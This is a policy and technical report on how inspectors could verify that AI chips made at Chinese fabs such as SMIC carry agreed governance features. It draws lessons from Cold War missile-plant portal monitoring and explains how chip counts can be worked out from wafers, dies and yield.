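# Verifying at the fab that domestically made AI chips carry agreed governance features

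## What would inspectors at a chip fab have to confirm?

AI chips are processors built to train and run large AI models. Each has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and usually stacks of fast memory beside them. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips at once, and few factories (fabs) can make the logic dies. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that states use this bottleneck to check compliance with AI agreements. In one version, every AI chip would carry agreed governance features, which are hardware functions such as a unique identity or the ability to prove what firmware (built-in control software) the chip is running. A state that makes its own chips, as China does at the fabs of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), would then be a host state, meaning that it would have to let inspectors confirm that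 its fabs build in those features.

No agreement to verify AI chips' governance features at the fab is in force as of December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither understanding provides for inspecting chip production, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military one will work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, says that arrangements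 both sides could accept still need research and testing.

### Two claims

Inspectors would have to confirm that every AI chip leaving the host state's production lines has the agreed functions, that those functions work, and that the state has declared the same number of chips as it made. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical agreement with similar requirements. Its parties must keep certain design features, including a unique identifier, in all their cutting-edge AI chips. They must also report to an international organisation the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of those chips and of the machines that make them.

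Random sampling from a fab's declared list cannot detect chips left off that list, however large the sample. Suppose a fab makes 600,000 chips but declares only 500,000, all with flawless features. The other 100,000 could have no features, because inspectors would never examine them. For violations among the listed chips, Baker gives a formula for the number of chips to examine, n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N), where N is the number of chips on the list, M is the number in violation and p is the desired chance of picking at least one of them. If one listed chip in a hundred lacks a feature, 230 random picks give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip.

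If the count is exact but the features are faulty, inspectors know how many chips exist but cannot trust anything those chips report about themselves. They could still use the count to support a cap on production or to work out how many chips to watch with cameras in data centres. But if the faulty feature is the chip's identity, the count can become unreliable too, because two chips that share one secret key appear as a single chip in a register that checks chips remotely.

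### From design to shipment

Engineers first describe the chip's circuits in a language that resembles computer code, and specialist software turns this source code into a plan of transistors and wires. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the main suppliers of this software and notes that the designer also needs a process design kit, which each fab issues for its own production process. A governance feature is easiest to read in the source code, where an expert can find the block that checks signatures and follow what it does.

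The designer then sends the fab a layout file, which records every shape on every layer of the chip. Inspectors could take a hash of the file, a short string computed from its whole contents that would change if the file were later altered. A mask shop transfers the shapes to photomasks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print each layer onto silicon. An advanced chip needs several dozen masks. Inspectors can count, seal and examine them, and a fab cannot print a changed layer in volume without a changed mask.

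Wafer processing comes next and takes around three months. Machines add, pattern and etch one layer after another on blank wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. The wafers travel in closed carriers, and the factory's control software logs each carrier at each machine. Inspectors could check deliveries of blank wafers against invoices, pull half-finished wafers off the line, and examine the detailed log, which the host state's own staff keep.

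Before a wafer is cut, a tester probes each die and maps which ones work. Inspectors would use the share that work, called the yield, to calculate how many chips a given number of wafers produces, but at first they would have to rely on the host state's figure. A saw or laser then separates the dies, and the failed ones are scrapped. Inspectors would have to account for the scrap too, because a working die that the map lists as failed could leave the fab as waste.

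A packaging plant mounts the logic dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from other factories. An inspector there can count the dies and memory stacks that arrive and the packages that leave. The move between plants is a weak point. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that the facilities for these later steps are less concentrated than fabs, and proposes secure, verifiable transport for the wafers and then for the dies. The most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing.

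The maker tests the finished package and, at this point or earlier, loads or registers the device key, a secret number unique to that chip. The key register should have one entry per working chip, so inspectors can compare it with the packaging plant's output. Shipment adds crates, serial numbers and customer records. In Shavit's scheme, the chain of custody ends in a directory that links each chip's identity to an owner, who must report resale or damage.

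Inspectors can most easily check the two claims at opposite ends of this process. A reviewer can read a feature in the source code but can barely see it in a sealed package. Chips are easier to count once packaged, because each package holds one chip, while a blank wafer could yield an unknown number. Inspectors therefore need a continuous link between the design they read at the start and the chips they count months later.

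### The features and the hardware they need

A serial number alone can't uniquely identify a chip, because anyone can copy it onto another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using either a private key or a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations that differ from chip to chip. A chip with a private key can sign messages that anyone can check with the matching public key but nobody can forge without the private key. The hardware consists of one-time fuses or protected memory to store the key, a circuit that signs with it, and wiring that prevents the key from being read out.

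Secure boot means that the chip starts only with firmware that an approved party has signed. The chip needs a small program in read-only memory, a permanent copy of the approver's public key, and a circuit to check the signature. It also needs a counter that only goes up, because otherwise an owner could reload an older, validly signed version of the firmware that lacks the agreed functions.

Attestation builds on both. As the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware and stores the hash where later software cannot alter it. The chip then uses the device key to sign the hash together with a new random number from the inspector, so that the owner cannot replay an earlier response.

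An operating licence is a signed permission that expires. Scher and Thiergart describe one that names the chip, covers a fixed amount of computing or time, and is signed by a regulator or the other party to the agreement. A data centre with no internet connection could receive it on a physical drive. To enforce the licence, the chip needs the signer's public key, memory that survives a power cut, a clock or counter the owner cannot reset, and a switch that controls the main processor. Measuring how much computing the chip has done is the least mature part, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes.

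Several of the other parts are ordinary products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes some on-chip security features as already commonplace because customers want them for cybersecurity. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a private key, though Scher and Thiergart think it unclear how well the chip protects it. The functions also depend on one another. Anyone who copies a device key can imitate the chip, so its attestations can no longer be trusted and two chips can use one licence.

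### The host state as adversary

Hardware security researchers have long worried about dishonest suppliers, typically a fab that adds a hardware Trojan (a hidden change to the circuitry) to a customer's design. The customer has advantages in this case, because it holds a true copy of the design, chooses which chips to test, and can switch suppliers.

Inspectors in a host state have none of these. The designer could show them clean source code and send the fab something else. The mask shop could keep a second set of masks for some layers. Test engineers could mark working dies as defective, and whoever loads the keys could save copies. In ordinary commerce, mismatches between different firms' books would expose the fraud, but a government that directs all the firms can make the books agree. Inspectors would therefore have to treat its documents as declarations and check them against physical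 objects that the host state did not choose.

Researchers have recognised the problem but mostly left it open. In a footnote, Shavit raises the possibility that the chipmaker and the chip's owner collude on firmware with a backdoor, but the paper leaves the full problem of supply-chain attacks out of scope. As a partial remedy, Shavit suggests that designers use open-source security blocks, which distrustful parties can read for themselves, though a published design does not prove that the fab followed it. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for on-chip verification, and describe checking whether a scanned chip layout matches its declared design as an unsolved research problem. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and name backdoors added during production as one of its options.

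The structure of China's chip industry makes the assumption reasonable. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes the telecoms company Huawei as SMIC's principal customer, so the leading designer and the leading fab already work closely together. An article in the journal American Affairs describes a vice premier as the central authority over the sector and reports pressure on SMIC to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its foreign equipment to the limit. It also reports that other firms are wary of Huawei's growing dominance, so perfect cooperation among thousands of employees in rival companies is a worst case. Disgruntled insiders might talk, but a sensible inspection plan would not depend on that.

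Shavit models the inspected party, here the host state, as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Such a state cannot refuse inspectors entry, because refusal would count against it. Any cheating has to look like normal production to inspectors who return every month.

### Routes to an ungoverned chip

In an appendix on chip accounts, Baker goes through the ways a state could end up with chips outside the agreement and pairs each with methods borrowed mainly from nuclear arms control. Baker says the appendix is meant to show that such verification could be done and is not a policy recommendation.

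| Route | What the state does | Countermeasures Baker lists |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reported output | Runs declared machines and reports too few chips | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; checks on purchases of materials; continuous monitoring of the fab's perimeter and exits |
| Undeclared machines in a declared fab | Adds equipment, perhaps in a secret room | Searches for machines; comparison of the building with its declared plans; checks on purchases; monitoring of what goes in and out |
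| Undeclared fabs | Builds a whole plant in secret | Satellites and other national intelligence; monitoring of suppliers' sales; inspections of suspect sites |
| Diversion after production | Removes declared chips from storage, data centres, transit or the plant meant to destroy them | Random checks that listed chips are present; video surveillance; inspectors at the destruction of old chips |
| Tampering with features | Alters declared chips at known sites | Examination of randomly chosen chips, including soon after production; video surveillance |

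A fab could under-report its output by giving a falsely low yield figure and moving the undeclared chips out of the plant, without a hidden building or smuggled machine. An undeclared fab would be a very large thing to hide, but inspectors at the declared fabs would never come across it. Inspectors would also have more than one Chinese company to watch. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) relays a Reuters report that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has developed the capacity to make 7-nanometre chips, which are advanced enough to matter here.

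Tampering is the only one of the five routes that targets the governance features; the other four target the chip count. Baker mostly considers tampering with chips that were sound when they left the factory, which inspection has a good chance of detecting. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later examination, and a camera in the data centre might catch the tampering as it happens.

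A host state that controls its own designer would do better to build the flaw in from the start than to tamper with chips later. The chips would show no damage, the cameras would record nothing odd, and every chip would look like its neighbours because all of them came from the same altered masks. Of the protections Baker counts against tampering, only the examination of sample chips and the chance that an insider speaks up would remain. A footnote in Baker's appendix suggests that inspectors might also examine the chip-making machines to verify that they build in the right devices, but warns that this could be much harder technically, more disruptive, and more worrying for industrial secrets. Inspectors at the fab therefore have to consider flaws present from the first mask as well as later tampering.

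### Existing proposals for fab inspection

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include some tracking of chip production and three include fab inspections, but the inspections get little space. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives them a few paragraphs. It suggests that inspectors could bound a plant's output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, and could examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, to check for the agreed mechanisms. It lists concealing unauthorised manufacturing capabilities as the way to evade such inspections.

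In one table entry, Scher and Thiergart list inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and interviews with fab employees. In another, they propose that experts from each country evaluate the chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives one line each to inspecting fabs and verifying that new chips carry governance mechanisms to specification. In a short section on the supply chain, Shavit suggests continuous video of key machines, as at nuclear fuel plants. Baker's list of methods is the fullest, but none of these sources specifies how many wafers to pull from the line, what instrument to use to examine a die, or how large a discrepancy should count as a violation.

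Much of the optimism in this literature also comes from a supply chain that is not China's. The notes to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, call monitoring relatively easy because NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. SMIC makes chips for Huawei without NVIDIA's designs, TSMC's fabs or extreme ultraviolet machines. The American Enterprise Institute describes Chinese chipmakers acquiring and repurposing older lithography tools, so inspectors who watched only NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML's newest machines would miss this production.

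## What did watching the gates of missile plants achieve, and would it work at a fab?

In portal monitoring, inspectors continuously watch a plant's exits and perimeter without going inside. American inspectors monitored a Soviet, later Russian, missile plant this way from 1988 to 2009. Baker lists the method as one way to catch a fab that ships more chips than it declares. A host state might accept it more readily than other inspections because the inspectors don't see the factory's processes.

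Monitoring the gates of missile plants began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To check that production had stopped, each side could post up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant in the other's territory for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals whose plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where Hercules Plant No. 1 had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

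### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The first 24 American inspectors started work on 2 July 1988. They patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched every road vehicle and railcar that left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, and shifts ran around the clock. A nurse on the team later described 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. The inspectors lived in a compound of about one hectare, had to ask a day ahead to leave it, and went out only under escort.

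A Soviet team of 22 began work at Magna on 5 July. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they walked the two-mile fence at random times and watched the gates of a working plant, which 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week.

A size rule kept this work manageable. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required large cargo to leave through a single portal and allowed the plant at most two other exits, both with sensors. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency. Inspectors could weigh and measure any departing vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. The plant had to declare anything bigger before it reached the portal. At Magna, the Soviets checked declared loads with a tape measure and a fixed rod, looking for anything longer than 3.68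 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage.

### Telling a permitted missile from a banned one

Votkinsk was harder to monitor because the plant still made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage resembled that of the SS-20, and the two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages, enclosed in the canisters, differed in length by 20 centimetres (2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25). *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) explains that American inspectors had to be sure no SS-20 was leaving inside the slightly larger SS-25.

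The negotiators agreed on two remedies. Eight times a year, the inspectors could pick a missile and have its canister opened. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year, eight random openings would have a one in ten chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, and about a two in three chance of finding at least one if there were ten. The openings could therefore deter a large violation but would probably miss a small one.

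The other remedy was to X-ray every missile railcar with a large machine called CargoScan. A cable would pull the car through a shielded building while inspectors measured the second stage on the image. The Americans regarded CargoScan as critical to the arrangement, but it arrived late. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to build a rail spur, a foundation and a shielding wall. The two governments settled its operating rules only in December 1989, and the X-ray source was installed the following month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

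In late February 1990 Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that they also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal.

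On 1 March a missile railcar came out of the gate. The inspectors measured it, and their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the car into a building in the American compound, where they watched it for eight days. On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that it would leave without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States a treaty right, and asked them to open the canister. They did, and the inspectors used flashlights to see that the missile had three stages, as an SS-25 does. Two more missile cars left the same day after only a manual inspection, over American objections.

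Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the December agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors were scanning railcars by the end of the month. Lifflander writes that the Americans classed the incident as a treaty "ambiguity", not a violation. He adds that the plant's managers also faced a pressure unrelated to secrecy, because their customer, the Defence Ministry, fined them for late deliveries. They estimated that this delay would cost them $27,000.

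### How the monitoring ended

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which covered long-range missiles, took effect in December 1994 and gave the Americans another reason to be at Votkinsk. They also monitored a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine, but only from January to May 1995. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* gives 31 May 2001 as the end of INF monitoring at both Votkinsk and Magna. The X-ray checks at Votkinsk ended at the same time, because START did not allow them.

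START relied more on paperwork and numbering. The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to the treaty, required Russian escorts to announce each large load at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal and to state in writing how many missiles it held and of what type. Each mobile missile carried a unique identifier that the monitors could read as the missile left.

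Russia's right to monitor a plant in Promontory, Utah, lapsed in April 2001 because the United States had stopped making its Peacekeeper missile. After that, only the United States had inspectors at the other side's plant. Eight years later, Russia cited this imbalance when it refused to let American inspectors stay at Votkinsk under a new treaty, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). The last Americans left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired.

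The United States had also left the Votkinsk mission out of its own proposal of November 2008, according to a Bush administration official quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009). The administration no longer planned to limit missiles, so it saw no need to count every one. The New START treaty replaced the monitoring with a requirement to report within 48 hours when any treaty-limited item leaves a production plant, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

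### What the gate counts were worth

The inspectors at Votkinsk had good confidence that no SS-20 had left through the gate. They were less confident before March 1990, when they could rely only on measurements and the eight openings a year.

The Votkinsk inspectors also counted permitted mobile missiles, which are hard to find once they leave the factory. Brookings' *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On* credits them with giving the United States a good count. Lewis (2009), in *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*, says the purpose was to be confident that the other side was not breaking out of the treaty with missiles designed to be hard to find. AI chips are also much easier to hide than the plants that make them, so the same reasoning favours counting them at the factory.

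Watching one factory's gate doesn't show what happens at any other factory. Russia later broke the INF Treaty with a missile it developed after the INF portals closed. Baker reports that the United States didn't accuse Russia until about five years after development began, and that the missile may have been impossible to identify as a violation until late in its flight tests. Chips need no flight tests that a foreign radar could pick up, so an undeclared fab would have to be detected some other way.

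### A missile and a box of wafers

The closed carriers that move wafers around a fab are small. Entegris' *A300 FOUPs*, a supplier's data sheet, describes one that holds 25 wafers and is designed for automated or manual handling. A similar carrier, described in Entegris' *Spectra FOUPs*, measures about 42 by 33 by 34 centimetres and weighs 7.3 kilograms when loaded, so one person can carry it away.

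The number of AI dies in a wafer carrier depends on the chip's design. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each. A carrier holds roughly 2,000 of the larger dies or 3,600 of the smaller ones, excluding incomplete dies at the wafers' edges but before any loss to defects. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated just over 2,600 missiles in total under the INF Treaty.

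The flow of declared carriers would be easy to handle. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's advanced wafers a month. It conservatively put SMIC's total advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month. Even that many would fill only 1,800 carriers a month, or 60 a day, which is close to the number of vehicles that passed through the gates at Magna.

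Undeclared wafers are the main difficulty because a state would need to smuggle out so few. Baker's rough calculations assume that a serious violation takes at least 10,000 AI chips running for a year. If each chip uses two of the larger dies and half of all dies work, 10,000 chips require 500 wafers. These fill 20 carriers, which together weigh under 150 kilograms and take up less than a cubic metre, so a van could move them in one trip. The 500 wafers would be about 0.2 percent of those that SemiAnalysis allotted to Ascend over a year.

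The size rule that let inspectors at Votkinsk skip most of the traffic would therefore be useless at a fab, because every car, toolbox and waste bin leaving it is big enough to hold wafers. A 30-centimetre wafer is less than a millimetre thick, weighs about 125 grams and, once out of its carrier, fits in a flat case inside a rucksack. One smuggled wafer a day, at the same yield, would supply the dies for about 7,300 chips a year. A commercial thief would have to get past the fab's guards, but a host state could order them to let the wafers through.

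A fab also ships many products that an agreement on AI chips would allow. heise online's *Chinese chips* reports that SMIC has used its 7-nanometre technology for Huawei's phone processors, and that the two companies reportedly cut phone production to make room for AI chips. A carrier labelled as holding phone processors could hold AI dies instead, much as an SS-25 canister could have held an SS-20. Even under a complete ban on new AI chips, inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chip, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

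This kind of mislabelling is easier to catch than its missile equivalent. The dies form a visible grid on the wafer, so a photograph shows their size and can be compared with a picture of the declared product. If inspectors opened one carrier in ten at random, about six a day, and the state mislabelled 20 carriers in a year, the inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of opening at least one of those 20.

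Photographs would not help verify the governance features, though, because a chip with a sabotaged identity circuit can have the same outline, weight and grid as one with a working circuit. At Votkinsk, a legal missile differed from an illegal one by 20 centimetres, whereas the two chips might differ by only a few altered transistors among billions. A portal at the fab can help with the count, but inspectors would have to verify the features elsewhere.

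Missiles also left Votkinsk complete, whereas wafers leave a fab uncut and can be only partly processed. A chip-factory standard from the trade body SEMI refers to a special box for moving wafers between plants. A state could run the early steps at a declared fab and finish the wafers somewhere else, so the portal would have to count partly processed wafers too. START offers a modest precedent for monitoring parts, because at some plants monitors could check up to five times a year that no first-stage motors with nozzles attached were leaving.

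### What a fab portal would need

Arms control specialists still work on portal monitoring. *Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025), a report by American, South Korean and Australian institutions, divides the design of a portal monitoring system into the perimeter, the portal locations and the choice of sensors. No one has tested such a system at a fab for treaty purposes, so what follows adapts the missile-plant rules and this newer research to the way wafers move.

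The perimeter should be as small as possible. A fence around a whole industrial site would also enclose offices, canteens and older production lines, and inspectors would have to monitor all their traffic. A fence around only the building that makes advanced chips would leave fewer exits to watch, but inspectors would need to come onto the site, which the INF rules did not require at the missile plants. *Advanced Portal Monitoring for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Jennings, Alcorn and colleagues, 2024) considers "hallway" portals inside a facility as well as vehicle portals at its boundary. In a fab, a hallway portal would naturally go where carriers leave the clean production area for the shipping dock.

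Many sensors from nuclear work would be no use at a fab. Jennings and colleagues observe that past research on portals for arms control concentrated on detecting radiation, and silicon wafers give off no useful radiation signal. Of the additional sensors they discuss, load cells, which measure weight, look the most relevant.

Each carrier would need a number and a seal that belong to the inspectors. Fabs already track carriers with radio tags, and SEMI has a standard for the link between tag and reader, but the host state controls those tags and could copy them. Following START's example, the fab would announce each shipment in advance, stating the product and the number of wafers. An inspector would weigh the carrier, check the declared contents, and close it with a tamper-evident seal. A full carrier weighs about three kilograms more than an empty one, and a decent scale could detect one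 extra or missing wafer, a difference of 125 grams. The scale should also belong to the inspectors. Under START the inspected side supplied the weight sensors, according to the State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, but that would be a poor arrangement when such small differences matter.

X-ray machines could look for wafers in bags, crates and machine parts sent out for repair. A single wafer lying flat is harder to find than a stack, because the beam crosses less than a millimetre of silicon. Operators would doubtless object, as the Soviets did at Votkinsk, that the rays might harm the product and the images might reveal its design. Before monitoring starts, the two sides could deal with much of this by testing the dose on scrap wafers and agreeing on what the machine may record and who keeps the images. They should also agree on what happens to a shipment during a dispute.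 In March 1990 the inspectors could fall back on opening the canister. To have the same option, inspectors at a fab portal would need a clean enclosure where they can open a carrier without ruining the wafers.

Checking people and waste would be the most unpleasant part of monitoring a fab's gates. Inspectors at Votkinsk did not have to search workers, because a missile is too large for a person to carry out. At a fab, inspectors would need to screen everyone leaving at every shift change, including managers and the host state's officials. They would also have to watch the fab crush its rejected and broken wafers before the waste left the site.

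These checks would take more staff than the missile plants needed. Keeping one post occupied day and night requires about four people working 42 hours a week. If a fab had five screening lanes for workers, two positions for carriers, one each for waste and vehicles, and a control room, those ten posts would need about 40 inspectors. Votkinsk had 30 places, which also had to cover linguists, medical staff and cooks. Scher and Thiergart rate the physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible within a year. The INF experience supports this for inspectors with tape measures, who were at work a month after the treaty took effect. But CargoScan took almost 22 months to come into regular use, even though the treaty already gave inspectors the right to such a machine.

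Traffic into the fab is easier to inspect. Baker suggests that inspectors also look for undeclared chip-making machines and construction materials entering the site. Lithography machines weigh many tonnes, so the size rule from the missile plants works here, at least for complete machines. Spare parts are harder to judge, because a busy fab receives them constantly and could assemble some of them into additional equipment.

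### A second portal at the packaging plant

A sealed carrier is only useful if someone trustworthy opens it, so the inspectors would need another portal at the packaging plant, where they would check each seal and number against the fab's shipments and watch the wafers go in. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also suggests monitoring logic dies, high-bandwidth memory, packaging, testing and server assembly.

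Inspectors at this portal would also catch dies that never passed through the fab's gate. SemiAnalysis attributes much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to a stockpile of dies made by TSMC. Inspectors posted only at SMIC would have missed those dies even with a perfect record, but at the packaging plant they would have seen unfamiliar dies arriving without a matching shipment from SMIC.

A portal at the packaging plant would do little about wafers smuggled out of the fab, because a state that smuggled them would send them to a packager the inspectors didn't know about. The fab's own gate has to stop those. The packaging portal protects the declared wafers, and the most awkward part is likely to be accounting for scrap. Inspectors may know that exactly 25 wafers arrived, but if the plant reports that half the dies failed, they need to see the failed dies, test some, and watch the rest being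 crushed.

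## Can the number of AI chips be worked out from wafers and yield?

Inspectors at a fab's gate could count the wafers that leave, but an agreement on AI chips requires a count of chips. They could work this out with a material balance, an account in which whatever entered the plant must equal whatever left it plus stock and scrap. Most entries are easy to count, since wafers carry serial numbers and a photograph shows how many dies each one holds. Yield is harder, because inspectors would have to take it from the host state's own test equipment, and a difference of a few percentage points can amount to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. They can avoid relying on that figure if they count the dies that fail as well as those that pass, and watch the fab destroy the failures.

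### From wafers started to chips finished

Epoch AI uses this kind of calculation to estimate how many wafers American chip designers consume. It divides the number of finished chips by the dies per wafer, the die yield and the packaging yield. Inspectors would instead multiply the number of wafers by those three figures to estimate the number of chips.

The table below works out the number of chips for an invented month at a fab whose product has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, like Huawei's Ascend 910C. The 30 percent die yield comes from an estimate for the 910C by the bank Mizuho Securities, reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The 80 percent packaging yield is Epoch AI's assumption for Huawei.

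| Entry | Example month | The fab's record | Inspectors' own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 20,600 | Lot log | Camera that reads wafer serial numbers at the first machine |
| Wafers scrapped | 600 | Scrap entries in the lot log | Sight of every scrapped wafer before crushing |
| Dies on the remaining 20,000 wafers | 1,600,000 (80 each) | Layout file | Photograph of the finished wafer |
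| Dies that pass the probe test | 480,000 (30 percent) | Wafer maps | Count of failed dies; retests of a sample |
| Packages assembled | 240,000 (two dies each) | Assembly log | Count of dies taken from each wafer; X-rays of sample packages |
| Packages that pass the final test | 192,000 (80 percent) | Final test log | Count of finished and failed packages |

Fabs already keep a record for every row. The lot log tracks each lot, the batch of wafers in one carrier, and records why staff removed any wafer. The wafer map from the probe test often grades each die as well as marking it good or bad. The packaging plant logs which dies go into which package, and the final tester logs a result for each package.

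The host state's staff keep all of these records, so inspectors would need a few instruments of their own. One camera could read each wafer's laser-marked serial number at the start of the line, and another at the probe tester could confirm that the same wafer arrived months later. Inspectors could also check the wafer count against the lithography machines' counters, which should show one exposure pass per wafer for each mask, plus repeats for misprinted layers. All of this is ordinary factory equipment, though nobody has yet used it to inspect a fab under a treaty.

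Fabs also run test wafers, which engineers use to check the machines and often polish and reuse, so deliveries of blank wafers won't match the number of product wafers. A state could log product wafers as test wafers, or good wafers as broken ones. If it hid 400 wafers a month this way, at a 30 percent yield they would hold 9,600 working dies, enough for 4,800 chips before packaging losses. In just over two months the state would have enough dies for 10,000 chips, the minimum for a serious violation in Baker's calculations. Inspectors would therefore need to see every scrapped wafer, including the pieces of broken ones.

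The account also has to include unfinished chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, JP Morgan analysts estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At 20,000 wafers a month, about 160,000 wafers, whole or already cut up, would be being processed, packaged or tested at any time. Inspectors could check this stock by picking serial numbers at random from the fab's list and asking to see those wafers.

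Unsold stock can easily confuse a count of chips, as company accounts show. Cambricon, a Chinese designer whose AI chips SMIC makes, reported that it produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI calculates from growth rates in the same annual report that Cambricon produced about 25,000 units in 2024 but sold about 39,000. It attributes the extra 14,000 to small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres. But the production figure covers those chips too, so at least some of the extra may have come from older stock.

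### Counting wafers and weighing uranium

Nuclear inspectors have used material balances for decades. At a plant that processes uranium or plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds the opening stock to whatever arrived, then subtracts whatever left and the closing stock. The remainder, called "material unaccounted for", is almost never zero, even when nothing has been diverted. The material moves as powder, gas or solution, some of it sticks inside the pipes, and every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. For planning, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.3 percent at a plant that makes uranium fuel and about 1 percent at one that separates plutonium.

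These small percentages can matter at a large plant. A fuel plant that handles 500 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4 percent, processes 20 tonnes of uranium-235. An error of 0.3 percent is 60 kilograms. The IAEA treats 75 kilograms of uranium-235 as a significant quantity for uranium of this grade, so one year's balance could not reliably reveal a 75-kilogram loss.

Power reactors are easier to account for, because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. A fab should resemble a reactor more than a fuel plant, because inspectors can count wafers without weighing them and no fraction of a wafer sticks to the inside of a machine. If the books list 20,000 wafers and inspectors find 19,999, the fab can't attribute the difference to measurement error. It has to produce the missing wafer, its fragments or convincing evidence of a clerical error.

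Dies can also be counted, so this advantage lasts until someone crushes them. Crushed silicon is a bulk material like uranium powder. Weighing it would prove little, because a 665-square-millimetre die weighs about 1.2 grams and so does the same area of an old test wafer. Inspectors should therefore count the failed dies before they are crushed.

Uranium atoms do not disappear inside a fuel plant, so all of them have to be accounted for. The same is true of the total number of dies, but the comparison fails at the probe test, where the working dies are counted. That number depends on how many dies the process happened to spoil, and a spoiled die can look exactly like a good one.

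### How many dies fit on a wafer

People outside a fab usually estimate the dies per wafer with a standard approximation:

N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, where the wafer's round edge cuts across the rectangular grid of dies. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a die of 665 square millimetres, the formula gives 106 − 26, or about 80. For the 400-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 950, it gives 177 − 33, or about 143. In its work on American chips, Epoch AI also allows for an unusable ring 3 millimetres wide at the edge, which would lower these figures to about 77 and 137.

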